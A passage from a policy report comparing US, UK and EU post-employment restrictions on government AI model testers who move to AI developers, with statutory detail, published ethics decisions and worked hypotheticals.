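**General standards.** Like the recusal rules on past jobs, the ban does not cover work on standards for a whole industry, even a very small one. In another FDA example, an employee drafts a rule for makers of a medical device that only three or four companies are known to make or develop. Because other companies could enter the market, the rule does not involve specific parties, so the employee may later represent one of the original companies when the agency applies the rule to it.

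Frontier AI resembles that market. A CAISI employee could write the method for judging whether a model's biology capabilities are dangerous, join a developer, and then argue to CAISI about how the method applies to the developer's new model. The ban would apply only if she had also worked on the test of that model or the agreement behind it.

### Two years for supervisors

The second restriction covers managers who had official responsibility for a matter, even if they never worked on it. For two years after leaving government, they may not contact the government on someone else's behalf about any matter involving specific parties that was pending under their responsibility in their last year of service. This ban does not affect ordinary testers, because they do not have official responsibility for their own assignments.

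Elizabeth Kelly, the former institute director, now works at Anthropic. If this ban applies to her in the usual way, it would bar her until February 2027 from arguing Anthropic's case to the government on any test or developer agreement that was pending at the institute during her last year there. She could still advise the people who do. There is no public evidence that she has broken the rule.

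Recusal does not remove official responsibility. If an FDA division director stays out of the review of an Alzheimer's drug because a brother led the team that developed it, and a deputy takes over, the director remains responsible for the review and faces the two-year ban after leaving government. In *Post-Employment Conflict of Interest Restrictions* (2008), the Office of Government Ethics rejected an agency's request to let recusal remove this responsibility, citing a court's warning that employees could otherwise recuse themselves from chosen matters and then work on them for the other side soon after leaving.

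Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations would therefore not exempt him from this ban if he supervised the people who run them, but as a senior technical adviser he might not supervise anyone. These post-employment bans do not apply while he remains at CAISI, although separate statutes restrict current officials from representing outside parties.

### One year for senior staff

The third restriction is the closest the statute comes to a general cooling-off period. For one year, a former senior employee may not ask their old agency for official action on anyone else's behalf. The ban applies even if they never worked on the subject or it arose after they left, and it covers broad policy as well as matters concerning a single company.

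For most civilians, "senior" depends on pay. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* sets the threshold at 86.5% of the basic pay for Level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the government's top posts. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists Level II pay as $228,000, so the threshold is $197,220. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) gives the same figure.

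Few CAISI testers are likely to reach the pay threshold for senior staff. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, where the highest basic rate is only about $164,000. The supplement for expensive areas does not count as basic pay, and even with it, pay cannot exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is $197,200, or $20 below the threshold. NIST has its own pay bands but ties them to the same scale. The people most likely to be senior are CAISI's director, other executives and perhaps a few scientists in specially paid posts. CAISI does not appear to publish a list of them.

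The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) covers all employees below the senior level. The testers who know a model best are usually in this group, so they have no general cooling-off period, even though an executive who knows the model only from a summary does.

Part-time experts can also count as senior. The government multiplies their hourly rate by 2,087, the number of federal working hours in a year, so anyone paid about $94.50 an hour or more reaches the pay threshold. They face the one-year ban only if they worked on at least 60 days in the year before leaving. Even an hour's work generally counts as a day, so an adviser who works two hours a day on 65 days can face the ban.

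The one-year general ban starts when someone leaves the senior post, even if they stay in government. A CAISI director who spent a year in an adviser's job below the pay threshold would therefore no longer be under the ban when they left government. The Office of Government Ethics can also waive the ban for posts covered only because of their pay, if the ban makes it unduly hard to hire qualified people and a waiver would not create the potential for undue influence. CAISI could make a good case that the ban hurts hiring, but it would be harder to rule out potential undue influence by someone who oversees tests of a future employer's products.

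### Which agency is off limits

The one-year ban applies to the person's former agency, which could mean the whole Commerce Department or only part of it. A leaflet from the Department of Commerce (2009) treated NIST as a separate agency for most senior staff. If that still applies, a former CAISI executive could not lobby NIST for a year but could immediately lobby the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is also part of Commerce and controls exports of AI chips. A Senate-confirmed presidential appointee would be barred from lobbying the entire department for that year.

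CAISI's change of name does not affect the ban. In an example in the regulation, a chemist leaves the Agency for Clean Rivers, which then expands and becomes the Agency for Clean Water. If it is substantially the same body, the ban extends to the whole agency, including employees who have joined since.

Moving staff to the White House could have a larger effect on whom they may lobby after leaving government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. The statute treats an official on formal loan from one agency to another as an employee of both, so a senior official who left within a year of such a loan would be barred from lobbying both NIST and the White House. The law does not allow the president's executive office to be split into separate agencies, so the ban would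 cover the whole office, along with the president and vice president. The informal reporting line that ABC News described probably would not extend the ban to the White House.

White House pay also matters because of a fourth restriction, on "very senior" staff. This covers people paid at Level I ($253,100) in most of the executive branch, and at Level II or above in the president's executive office. For two years, they may not seek official action on someone else's behalf from their former agency or from any Executive Schedule official in any department. The Department of Commerce's *2017 Summary of Post-Employment Activities Rules* (2017) listed the secretary as the only person in the department under this ban. A CAISI official would have to move to a much more senior post to come under it.

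Another one-year restriction could affect cooperation between testing bodies. Former senior and very senior staff may not represent a foreign government before US officials, or help or advise one that is trying to influence a US agency's decision. If CAISI's director resigned and joined AISI, then for a year the former director could not help the British government persuade CAISI to share a test result, even behind the scenes, though they could give OpenAI the same behind-the-scenes help.

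### Staff on loan

Some testing staff remain employees of another organisation while working for the government. Rob Reich, a political scientist, advised the US AI Safety Institute on loan from Stanford University. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities to lend staff to federal agencies in this way. The post-employment rules apply to these staff when the loan ends, even if the government did not pay them.

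Whether a loaned academic counts as senior depends on a complicated pay test. Their total pay, from the university and the government together, must reach $197,220. In addition, one of these must be true:

- the federal post ordinarily pays at least that much
- the government paid the academic a supplement directly
- the government reimbursed the university by at least that amount

In the official example, a university pays someone $5,000 less than the threshold and the host department adds $25,000. The combined pay makes the person a senior employee, even though the employee who previously did the work was on the General Schedule. When the Office of Government Ethics was writing the rule, four parts of the Defense Department objected that this approach gave too little weight to who was paying and how much responsibility the job carried. The office kept the approach because it followed a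 Justice Department opinion from 2000.

A well-paid professor could thus face a one-year ban that did not apply to a career tester in the same office. Whether the ban applied to Reich is not public. It would have mattered little on Reich's return to Stanford, because the statute exempts people who contact their old agency as part of their duties for an accredited university. The permanent and two-year bans have no such exemption, so a loaned professor who had worked on a grant application from the university while in government could not later argue for that application on the university's behalf.

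Apart from its university exemption, the statute distinguishes little between employers. A former senior official who joined METR would face the same one-year ban as one who joined OpenAI, although METR sells no models.

Congress set stricter rules for staff on loan from private companies. In 2002 it created an exchange programme for information technology staff, and anyone a company lends to an agency under that programme counts as senior, whatever their pay. For a year after the loan ends, they may not represent anyone in connection with a contract with that agency, or help someone else to do so. A developer's engineer who came to CAISI this way could not even advise colleagues representing the developer on such a contract. The ban might not cover a voluntary testing agreement, however, if the agreement does not count as a contract.

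### Supplying scientific and technical information

An exception for scientists could matter a good deal to former testers. It lifts the permanent, two-year and one-year bans on contacting the government, but only for communications "solely for the purpose of furnishing scientific or technological information". The restrictions on helping foreign governments and on contract advice by people whom companies had lent to the government still apply.

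A former employee can use this exception by following a procedure that the agency accepts. Alternatively, the agency head can consult the Office of Government Ethics and publish a certification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agency head must certify that the person has outstanding technical qualifications, that the matter requires them and that the person's involvement would serve the national interest. In *18 U.S.C. § 207(j) Waiver of Certain Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2002), the Office of Government Ethics agreed that a former employee could give technical information to their old agency.

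Some agencies have standing procedures for exempting scientific and technological communications from these restrictions. NASA's, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for scientific and technological communications*, requires the former employee to state which restriction applies, which NASA programmes they worked on, and that they are only supplying scientific or technological information. The Energy Department published its own procedure in the Federal Register (2010).

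The Department of Commerce's *2009 Post-Employment Rules* (2009) were stricter, requiring the secretary's approval and a notice in the Federal Register. If that is still the practice, a former CAISI employee who is now an engineer at a developer would need the secretary's approval to rely on the exception for a technical call. CAISI could simplify the process with a short form like NASA's.

Under such a procedure, a former tester could explain to her old colleagues how to run the developer's model, why it fails on a particular tool, or how to reproduce an attack she had found. She might not need the exception to state undisputed facts, since doing so may involve no intent to influence. The exception would be most useful on topics where a dispute is possible, because a factual answer could otherwise break the law.

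The exception probably does not let her argue for her employer. An older version of the regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for scientific and technological information* (2003), allowed a free exchange of technical information regardless of what the person had worked on before, but former senior employees were not to argue that a proposal should be accepted. The Office of Government Ethics removed that version in 2008, but the word "solely" in the statute supports the same reading.

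In AI testing, information and argument can be hard to separate. For example, it is a technical fact that certain transcripts came from an old version of the model, but that fact may also be the developer's best reason for asking CAISI to withdraw a finding. A careful developer would have the former tester explain the versions in writing and have someone else ask for the withdrawal.

### A tester who joins the developer she tested

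Suppose a CAISI tester earns a base salary of $150,000 and supervises nobody. In autumn she tests developer A's new model and writes part of the findings. She later starts job talks with A, recuses herself from work involving A, and leaves to join the company on 1 January. She has no approval to use the scientific-information exception.

| Time after leaving | She may | She may not |
|---|---|---|
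| First week | Work on the model she tested, draft A's reply to CAISI and advise A on whom to approach | Sign the reply, call her old team to dispute the findings or attend a meeting to defend A's position |
| First year | Represent A on matters she did not work on, comment for A on standards she helped to write, and lobby Congress | Argue A's case to any federal agency on the test she worked on, or on the next model if it is part of the same matter |
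| Third year | Do everything she could do in the first year | Argue A's case on the old matter, if it is still open |

Only the permanent ban affects her, so her position barely changes over the three years. The ban would stop restricting her only if the matter ended. If she joined developer B instead, the same ban would stop her from arguing to the government on B's behalf about A's test, but not from representing B on a test of B's own model that she had never worked on.

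Suppose her division head, who earns $210,000, joins A on the same day. For the first year, the division head may not seek any official action from NIST for A, even on a standard that NIST began writing after they left. In the second year, they may approach NIST about new matters, but not about tests that were pending in the division during their last year in government. From the third year, only the permanent ban remains, which covers tests they took part in, including by directly and actively supervising the testers.

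Throughout all three years, both of them can sit in A's offices and prepare the colleagues who do talk to CAISI.

### Presidents' ethics pledges

Recent presidents have added to these limits by requiring their appointees to sign a pledge. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* lists pledges under Obama in 2009, Trump in 2017 and Biden in 2021. Obama's and Biden's pledges extended the one-year ban for senior appointees to two years. Trump's barred appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but he released them from the pledge as he left office in January 2021.

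Under Biden's pledge, senior appointees also agreed that, for a year after leaving government, they would not materially help others make lobbying contacts that the appointees could not make themselves. This came closer than the statute's main bans to stopping a former official from preparing what someone else would say to the government.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He does not appear to have replaced it, so no presidential pledge seems to be in force for people who join CAISI now. A new pledge would probably not cover most testers anyway, since the pledges bind political appointees and testers are usually career or fixed-term staff.

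## The UK business appointment rules and the AI Security Institute

An AISI tester who wants to join a developer usually has to get permission first, which the main American statute does not require. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, civil servants must apply before accepting a job with a company if they have dealt with it or seen its competitors' confidential information. The government can approve the move, attach conditions, delay it or advise that the job is unsuitable, but breaking the rules is not a crime.

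The rules apply to AISI's staff because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They cover civil servants on fixed-term contracts, so a researcher who joins for two years has the same duties as a career official of her grade. They also cover civil servants on loan to other organisations, but they do not mention people on loan to the civil service, such as an academic who works at AISI while still employed by a university. Any limit on that academic's next job would probably have to come from the loan agreement.

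One aim of the rules is to stop a company from gaining an improper advantage by hiring someone who has seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The American statute barely addresses this risk.

### Who must apply

The duty depends on grade. In the Senior Civil Service (SCS), deputy directors are in pay band SCS1, directors in SCS2 and directors general in SCS3.

| Grade | How long the rules apply after leaving | Which jobs need an application | Who decides |
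|---|---|---|---|
| SCS3 and permanent secretaries | Two years | All, including unpaid ones | The prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |
| SCS1 and SCS2 | Two years | Those that meet a trigger | The department |
| Below SCS1 | Usually one year | Those that meet a trigger | The department |

Most testers are probably below SCS1. A department can extend their one-year period to two years for particular posts if it has an exceptional case. DSIT could make that case for people who test unreleased models, but it does not appear to have said whether it has.

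Anyone at SCS2 or below must apply if at least one of these is true:

- in her last two years of service, she worked on policy affecting the new employer, or had access to unannounced policy or other privileged information affecting it
- in those two years, she was responsible for a regulatory or other decision affecting it
- in those two years, she had any official dealings with it
- she had repeated official dealings with it at any point in her civil service career
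- her work gave her access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors
- the new job involves lobbying the government
- the new job is consultancy in a field where she dealt with outside organisations in her last two years

These triggers are broad. A single call with a developer's engineers about access to a model would count as official dealings. A tester who has never worked with a developer's models would still have to apply under the rules if she had seen confidential information about a rival's models. Since AISI tests models from competing companies, nearly any tester who moves directly to a job at a developer will meet at least one trigger.

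Moves to private evaluators can also require approval. For example, a tester who had worked with METR on a project would need approval to take a job there.

A junior tester could spend a year at a university until the time limit passed, then join a developer without applying for approval under the rules, unless her post carried the longer period. This may not matter much for her knowledge of an unreleased model, which will usually be out by then, but her knowledge of how AISI designs its tests could stay useful for longer.

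### From form to decision

The tester must apply before she accepts the job, signs a contract or lets anyone announce the appointment. She does not have to apply when a recruiter first writes to her or during interviews. Until she has an offer she wants to take, her duty to declare interests while in post covers any conflict.

She fills in one of two forms. The Cabinet Office describes both in a guidance page also called *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. The shorter form is for lower-risk roles, including unpaid work, academic research and charity trusteeships. All other paid jobs need the longer form. A paid research post at a nonprofit evaluator would need the longer form, because the exception for charities covers only non-executive roles.

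On the form, the applicant describes the new job and her involvement in relevant matters while in government. Published decisions on senior people show that officials want to know whether the applicant met the company or made decisions about it, whether the government buys from it, what information she holds that it could use, and whether the new job involves contact with government. She has to provide evidence that the job is appropriate for someone who held her post.

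Someone in her management chain normally countersigns the form, and the department then decides. If it plans to impose conditions or a waiting period, it must first offer to discuss them with her. Afterwards it tells her new employer about the conditions and key staff in the department about any restrictions, so her old team should know if she is not supposed to lobby them.

**Privileged information.** The usual condition, which has no end date, bars a former official from using or disclosing non-public official information she got through her job. At AISI, it would cover information about a rival developer's unreleased model and the institute's own unpublished test methods, which a developer could use to train a model to do well on the tests. The Civil Service Commission (2025) reminds applicants that they may also have duties under the Official Secrets Act. But the condition is very hard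 to check and perhaps hard to obey. An engineer who knows that a certain attack defeated a rival's safeguards will find it hard not to think of that attack when she works on her new employer's safeguards.

A lobbying ban can last up to two years from a tester's last paid day. She may not contact ministers or officials to influence a decision, a policy or a contract for her new employer. Asking for a meeting and making introductions both count as lobbying. She may still answer the government's questions, accept an invitation to a meeting and supply facts through established channels. The ban covers every subject, unlike the American permanent ban, which covers only matters the tester worked on.

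Senior officials may not work or advise on their new employer's bids for government money. The ban also covers help behind the scenes, which is mostly legal in the United States. Departments can impose it on junior staff too. It could matter more to a tester who joins a nonprofit evaluator with government funding than to one who joins a large developer.

The department can also bar her from working on particular subjects at the new company, or impose a waiting period before she starts. Permanent secretaries must normally wait at least three months, but other grades have no minimum. If a wait is necessary, the department should try to find her other work in the meantime. If it can't, it may consider paying her, after consulting the Cabinet Office.

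Under the guidance, neither these conditions nor a delay will always be enough, for example when an official has seen commercially sensitive information. When they are not enough, the department should advise the official that it is not appropriate to take the job. Officials are also expected not to move into a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility, unless they can show that the move would cause no reasonable concern. AISI is not a regulator, so a tester could argue that she never had such responsibility.

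A return to a former profession counts in the applicant's favour, because she had experience of the sector before she entered government. Many testers could use this argument, since they came from developers. It fairly answers the worry that a company is buying skills the applicant gained at public expense, but it doesn't address the risk that she will share a rival's secrets she learned at AISI.

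### The change of October 2025

Until the government closed it on 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials wanted to take. According to the official notice, *ACOBA's closure* (2025), applications from former ministers now go to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, and those from officials go to the Civil Service Commission, which also regulates civil service recruitment.

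For senior officials, the reform mainly changed who gives the advice. Politicians sat on ACOBA but have no part in the new system for civil servants (Markson, 2025, *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*). Almost nothing changed for junior testers, because DSIT decided their applications before the reform and still does. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, wrote on her final day that the rules needed to be simpler and stronger, and that departments had to show more commitment (Markson, 2025, *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair*).

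The reform most relevant to testers is a new power to audit how departments handle applications from lower grades. The Civil Service Commission said in *The Audit Process* that it was starting with 20 ministerial departments and expected to publish results from autumn 2026. The 20 probably include DSIT. Markson (2026) reported in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* that the auditors will review application data for 2025-26 and look for inconsistencies between departments.

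The Civil Service Commission is also reviewing the rules. It began the review in April 2026, opened a public consultation in June and planned to finish in the autumn, after the first audits, according to its *Advising on exits* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have published the results of the audits or the review.

Others have proposed different changes to the rules. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a separate watchdog, called for stronger rules and more openness about who lobbies ministers and senior officials, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). In November the Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* presented reform as part of opening up the civil service, which suggests a greater concern with making it easier for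 people to move in and out. Both concerns are relevant to the AI Security Institute because it recruits from developers.

### Senior people who joined AI companies

The most detailed public decisions on jobs at AI companies concern Rishi Sunak, who set up the AI Safety Institute when he was prime minister. In October 2025 the government published letters of advice on his part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft. He was a minister and never tested a model, but the letters show how those giving the advice weigh the risks.

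In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Anthropic post, ACOBA found little reason to see the job as a reward. Sunak had met the company once, at a round table in 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. His information from office was 14 months old, and both the government and the AI industry had changed since. The committee was more concerned about his influence, and thought that any contact he initiated with the UK government for Anthropic would inevitably look like lobbying.

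It set five conditions. Sunak could not use privileged information, lobby the government, advise on government bids and contracts, or initiate contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf. He also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his time in office. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other senior staff would deal with the UK government.

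Microsoft had far more business with the government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that post describes a purchasing agreement worth about £9 billion over five years and notes that Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company in Britain. The committee still set almost identical conditions.

Except for the bar on privileged information, the conditions ran for two years from the day he left office. Just under nine months remained when the letters came out, and those conditions have now expired.

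The Civil Service Commission has continued this approach. In February 2026 it advised on Michael Potter, a former Government Chief Digital Officer who wanted to join the advisory board of UKAI, a trade body for AI companies. Its letter, *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organsiation Limited* (2026), sets conditions on the same five subjects. The commission also reasoned that Potter's information had lost value because more than 14 months had passed.

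A tester who joins a developer immediately after leaving AISI could not use that argument. The case of Michelle Donelan, a former science secretary, suggests what can happen when old and new work overlap closely. Donelan wanted to advise on online safety and free speech, which had been part of her ministerial job. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on the application shows that the committee considered whether the post was unsuitable, then imposed a waiting period and limited the role.

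### The science department's own decisions

DSIT publishes short summaries of its decisions on SCS1 and SCS2 staff and their equivalents, but not on more junior individuals. The summaries give the person's name, old and new jobs, and any conditions, but not the department's reasons. Its lists for July 2023 to March 2026 contain 13 decisions, none of which mentions AISI. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because no senior person left AISI for a job that needed approval, or because the job titles don't show where people worked.

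All 13 people had to keep privileged information to themselves. None had to wait before starting their new roles, and 12 received a lobbying ban of between six months and two years.

The exception was James Lowe, DSIT's Head of AI Engineering, whose job was also the closest to a tester's. Lowe left the civil service on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff the next day. DSIT approved the move on condition that Lowe stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic while still in government, not use privileged information, and keep checking the rules before taking other jobs.

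The department gave a one-year lobbying ban to Liam Wilkinson, its Head of AI Incubation, who left in March 2026 for an engineering job at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation (DSIT, 2026). It gave a two-year ban to a communications official who joined the charity One Small Thing. Without the department's reasons, it is hard to see why it treated a job at a frontier developer most lightly. It may have decided that an engineer would have little reason to lobby, but Wilkinson also took an engineering job.

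Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's policy team in March 2025, 18 days after leaving government. McGregor had to withdraw from live policy discussions at once, not engage with the UK government for three months, and not lobby for a year for policies or contracts that would benefit Anthropic in particular. The decision expressly allowed work on every part of the agreement Anthropic and the government signed that February. According to ACOBA's letter on Sunak, that agreement includes work with AISI on evaluating AI capabilities and security risks. A former official could therefore help manage Anthropic's relationship with AISI while under a lobbying ban.

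Some of the drafting is careless. The published conditions for Charlie Ogilvie, who moved to Universities UK in 2025, still listed both six months and a year as the length of a ban, and still had a placeholder for the employer's name. This gives little reason for confidence in the decisions on junior staff, which the public never sees.

### An AISI researcher joins a developer

Suppose a researcher below SCS1 has a two-year contract at AISI that ends in December. In May she tested an unreleased model from developer A, and in July she tested one from its rival, B. In September, while B's model is still unreleased, A offers her a research job.

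She has to apply, because she has had official dealings with A and has seen B's confidential information. She fills in the longer form, her manager countersigns it, and she cannot sign A's contract until DSIT decides. Meanwhile, she should stop testing both companies' models. DSIT's usual condition for an applicant's remaining time in government would not be enough, because it covers commercial discussions and a safety test is not obviously one. DSIT would need to add something like McGregor's withdrawal from live policy work.

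The procedure doesn't require anyone to recheck the test she ran in May. The rules aim to prevent officials from being swayed by the hope of a job, but the conditions mostly govern what she does next. A careful manager would ask a colleague with no tie to A to review her transcripts and conclusions.

If DSIT treats her as it treated Lowe, she could start at A the day after her contract ends, with a promise not to use what she knows about B. The guidance would justify stricter conditions, so DSIT could ask her to wait until B releases its model, or let her start at once but bar her from work where knowledge of B's weaknesses would help. Limiting her work would burden her less than a wait, but only A could see whether she complied, and A would benefit if she didn't.

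A waiting period would begin when her salary stopped. DSIT could extend her contract and give her work that doesn't involve any developer's secrets, or it could consider paying her while she waits. Whether to pay her depends partly on whether she had reason to expect a waiting period, and nothing in the published decisions would have led her to expect one.

Once she is at A, a one-year lobbying ban would stop her from asking AISI to soften a finding about any of A's models, including those she never tested. If AISI asked, she could still say which version of a model it had received. But DSIT's usual wording also allows contact on an employer's work where it is "aligned with government policy". Voluntary safety testing is government policy, so A might reasonably think she could be its everyday contact for AISI's tests. To prevent that, DSIT would have to word the condition more narrowly.

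DSIT would not publish any of this, because of her grade. If she had been a deputy director, it would probably have published a summary of the conditions about three months after the end of the quarter.

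## EU rules for AI Office staff and outside experts

The European Commission can bar former AI Office employees from joining a developer for up to two years after they leave. The AI Act's rules give the Commission no such power over the outside experts who evaluate models on its behalf, although those experts may see as many of a developer's secrets as Commission staff do. The Commission is likely to need outside experts because the AI Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

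### Article 16, step by step

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations governs what EU officials do after they leave their jobs. The regulations are part of the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962), which the EU has amended many times.

A former official who intends to take up an occupation within two years of leaving must tell the Commission, using a special form. This includes unpaid work, such as a seat on a developer's advisory board. Article 16 covers any occupation, including teaching, whereas the British rules for most civil servants apply only under certain conditions.

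The Commission can forbid a former staff member's new job, or attach any conditions it thinks fit, only if the job is related to her work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests. A job at developer A would meet both criteria for a tester who evaluated A's model. It would probably also meet them for a colleague who only wrote general test methods, since Article 16 doesn't require her work to have concerned a particular company. American law would let that colleague argue A's case to her old agency immediately.

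The Commission must consult a joint committee of staff and management and notify her of its decision within 30 working days. If it misses the deadline, the law treats its silence as consent, so delay helps her, whereas a British tester has to wait for an answer. The Commission has about six weeks to work out what she knows about several companies' unreleased models and which of her new tasks that knowledge would affect. Her former colleagues are best placed to answer those questions, but they are busy.

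Conditions can be specific. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gave examples in *New EU Staff Regulations adopted* (2013). The institution might bar a former official from contacting old colleagues, working on files she used to handle or serving clients she had dealt with. In extreme cases it could forbid the job for the full two years. The Commission might approve a tester's move but bar her from working on A's dealings with the AI Office, or on any project where knowing the weaknesses of a rival's next model would help.

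An outright ban would be harder to defend, because EU law protects the right to work. Europe's Rail (2018), an EU body that funds railway research, calls this right fundamental in its rules on Article 16 and therefore tells everyone involved to act quickly. A tester could reasonably argue that a two-year ban is disproportionate if the models she tested will be public within a few months.

The Commission must "in principle" prohibit senior officials, for 12 months after they leave, from lobbying its staff for a business, client or employer on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. This is narrower than the American one-year ban for senior staff, which covers every subject at their former agency. A former AI Office director could lobby the office about a matter that arose after the director left. The Commission generally reserves the term "senior" for directors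 and above, so nearly all testers would fall outside the automatic ban, though the Commission could impose a similar ban on a tester as a condition.

Under Article 17, a former official may never disclose information received in the line of duty unless it is already public or she has authorisation. The article does not mention using the information, whereas the standard British condition forbids both use and disclosure.

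Under Article 18, if a former official makes an invention related to the EU's work within a year of leaving, the law presumes that she made it in the course of her duties, and it belongs to the EU unless someone proves otherwise. A developer that hired an AI Office tester to build evaluation tools might have trouble patenting her first year's work. This is probably a small deterrent, since developers can keep such tools secret instead of patenting them.

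Each institution must publish a yearly list of the cases it assessed under the lobbying ban. The list covers only senior officials, as stated in the full title of the European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the publication of information concerning occupational activities* (2022). If a tester who was not a senior official joined a developer, outsiders would have no official record of any conditions placed on the move.

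The Commission may not check even the published cases carefully. *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2020) examined the cases of former senior officials, including some from DG CNECT, the department that now contains the AI Office. It concluded that the Commission seemed to have treated the ethics rules as "a mere formality". Corporate Europe Observatory is a committed critic, and its examples predate the AI Office.

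### Temporary, contract and seconded staff

The AI Office has recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who work for a limited term and are not permanent officials, but Article 16 still applies to them. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025) describes temporary and contract agents as bound "by analogy", meaning that the institution applies the officials' rules to them with any necessary adjustments. The European Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, has rules for its own staff that cover officials, temporary agents and contract agents. Those rules require the personnel unit to remind people of their duties in writing at least a month before they leave.

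The rule is harder on short-term staff. A specialist who leaves after a two-year contract must report new jobs for the next two years, and all her work at the AI Office falls within the three years that the Commission examines. She is also more likely to need another job soon.

Seconded national experts work for the Commission but remain employed by the national administrations, or some other organisations, that lend them. A separate Commission decision sets their terms, and Article 16 doesn't mention them. An expert normally returns to her employer when the secondment ends, so any limit on a later job at a developer would have to come from the secondment terms or her home country's rules. Those national rules could range from a British-style system that might cover her well to a weak one that might not cover her at all. The AI Act's confidentiality duty still applies to her because it covers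 everyone involved in applying the Act.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office, warn it about systemic risks and help it develop ways of evaluating models. The Commission appointed 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

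The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, during their term in a way that could affect their independence. The AI Act uses "provider" for a company that supplies an AI system or a general-purpose model, so the rule covers thousands of firms besides the frontier developers. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to meet the same test on the day they applied.

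Neither document sets a look-back period, so a researcher could resign from a developer on Friday and apply on Monday. She would have to disclose the job, because the application form covers the past five years of employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, legal representation, seats on decision-making or advisory bodies, and research support to her or her institution. The form also covers current investments. The declaration must include relevant circumstances of close family, defined as a spouse or registered partner, children and parents. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and the Commission must publish the declarations with the members' CVs.

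Under this approach, the European Commission's list of panel members includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The rule concerns a member's own contracts, so someone from a private evaluator can apparently serve even if her employer has agreements with developers. A strict ban on past or indirect ties would have excluded some of the people who know the most about testing these models. Publishing the ties at least lets readers discount a member's opinion.

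The Commission must also consider conflicts when it assigns work within the panel. If it appoints a member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the appointment could affect a task she already has and, if so, give that task to somebody else.

After her term, a panel member must keep the secrets she learned, but the regulation's independence and confidentiality articles do not limit where she works. This seems reasonable for most members, because the Commission pays them only for particular tasks and few of them will see much confidential material. If a member leading a task wants the Commission to demand information from a developer, a third of the panel must support the request, and only she and the colleagues assigned to that task may see the response. A ban on later jobs would heavily restrict the other members while protecting little confidential information.

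### Experts who evaluate models for the Commission

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The final rules for these experts are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

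These experts may learn a great deal about a developer, because the Commission can require it to provide its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access its own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may use the evaluation results to support a fine.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, the regulation requires it to "take into account" the expert's contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These presumably include employment contracts. The Commission must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for it. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. The Commission could appoint someone who left a developer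 three months ago to evaluate that developer's model, provided it had considered that employment and still judged the person independent.

Contracts with other providers also count, so a recent job at one provider is relevant to an evaluation of another, which is not normally the case under the American one-year rule.

A developer can object to an expert by sending the Commission reasoned observations. This is useful if the developer knows that the expert has just left a competitor, but a developer could also object to try to remove a tough evaluator. To guard against that, the regulation lets the Commission end an appointment because of a developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The Commission may also end an appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on her independence, or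 if she fails to protect confidential information.

The regulation requires her to stay independent "throughout the period of appointment" and to keep A's secrets, but it doesn't bar her from joining A the day after her appointment ends.

The same regulation does require disclosure when a developer's outside advisers take certain jobs. When the Commission is considering a fine, the developer can engage outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted file, which may contain other companies' secrets. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the adviser and the developer must promptly tell the Commission. The adviser must also give assurances that she no longer has the documents and will keep their contents secret. The regulation doesn't ban these moves, but the Commission could easily have required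 the same disclosure and assurances from its own evaluators.

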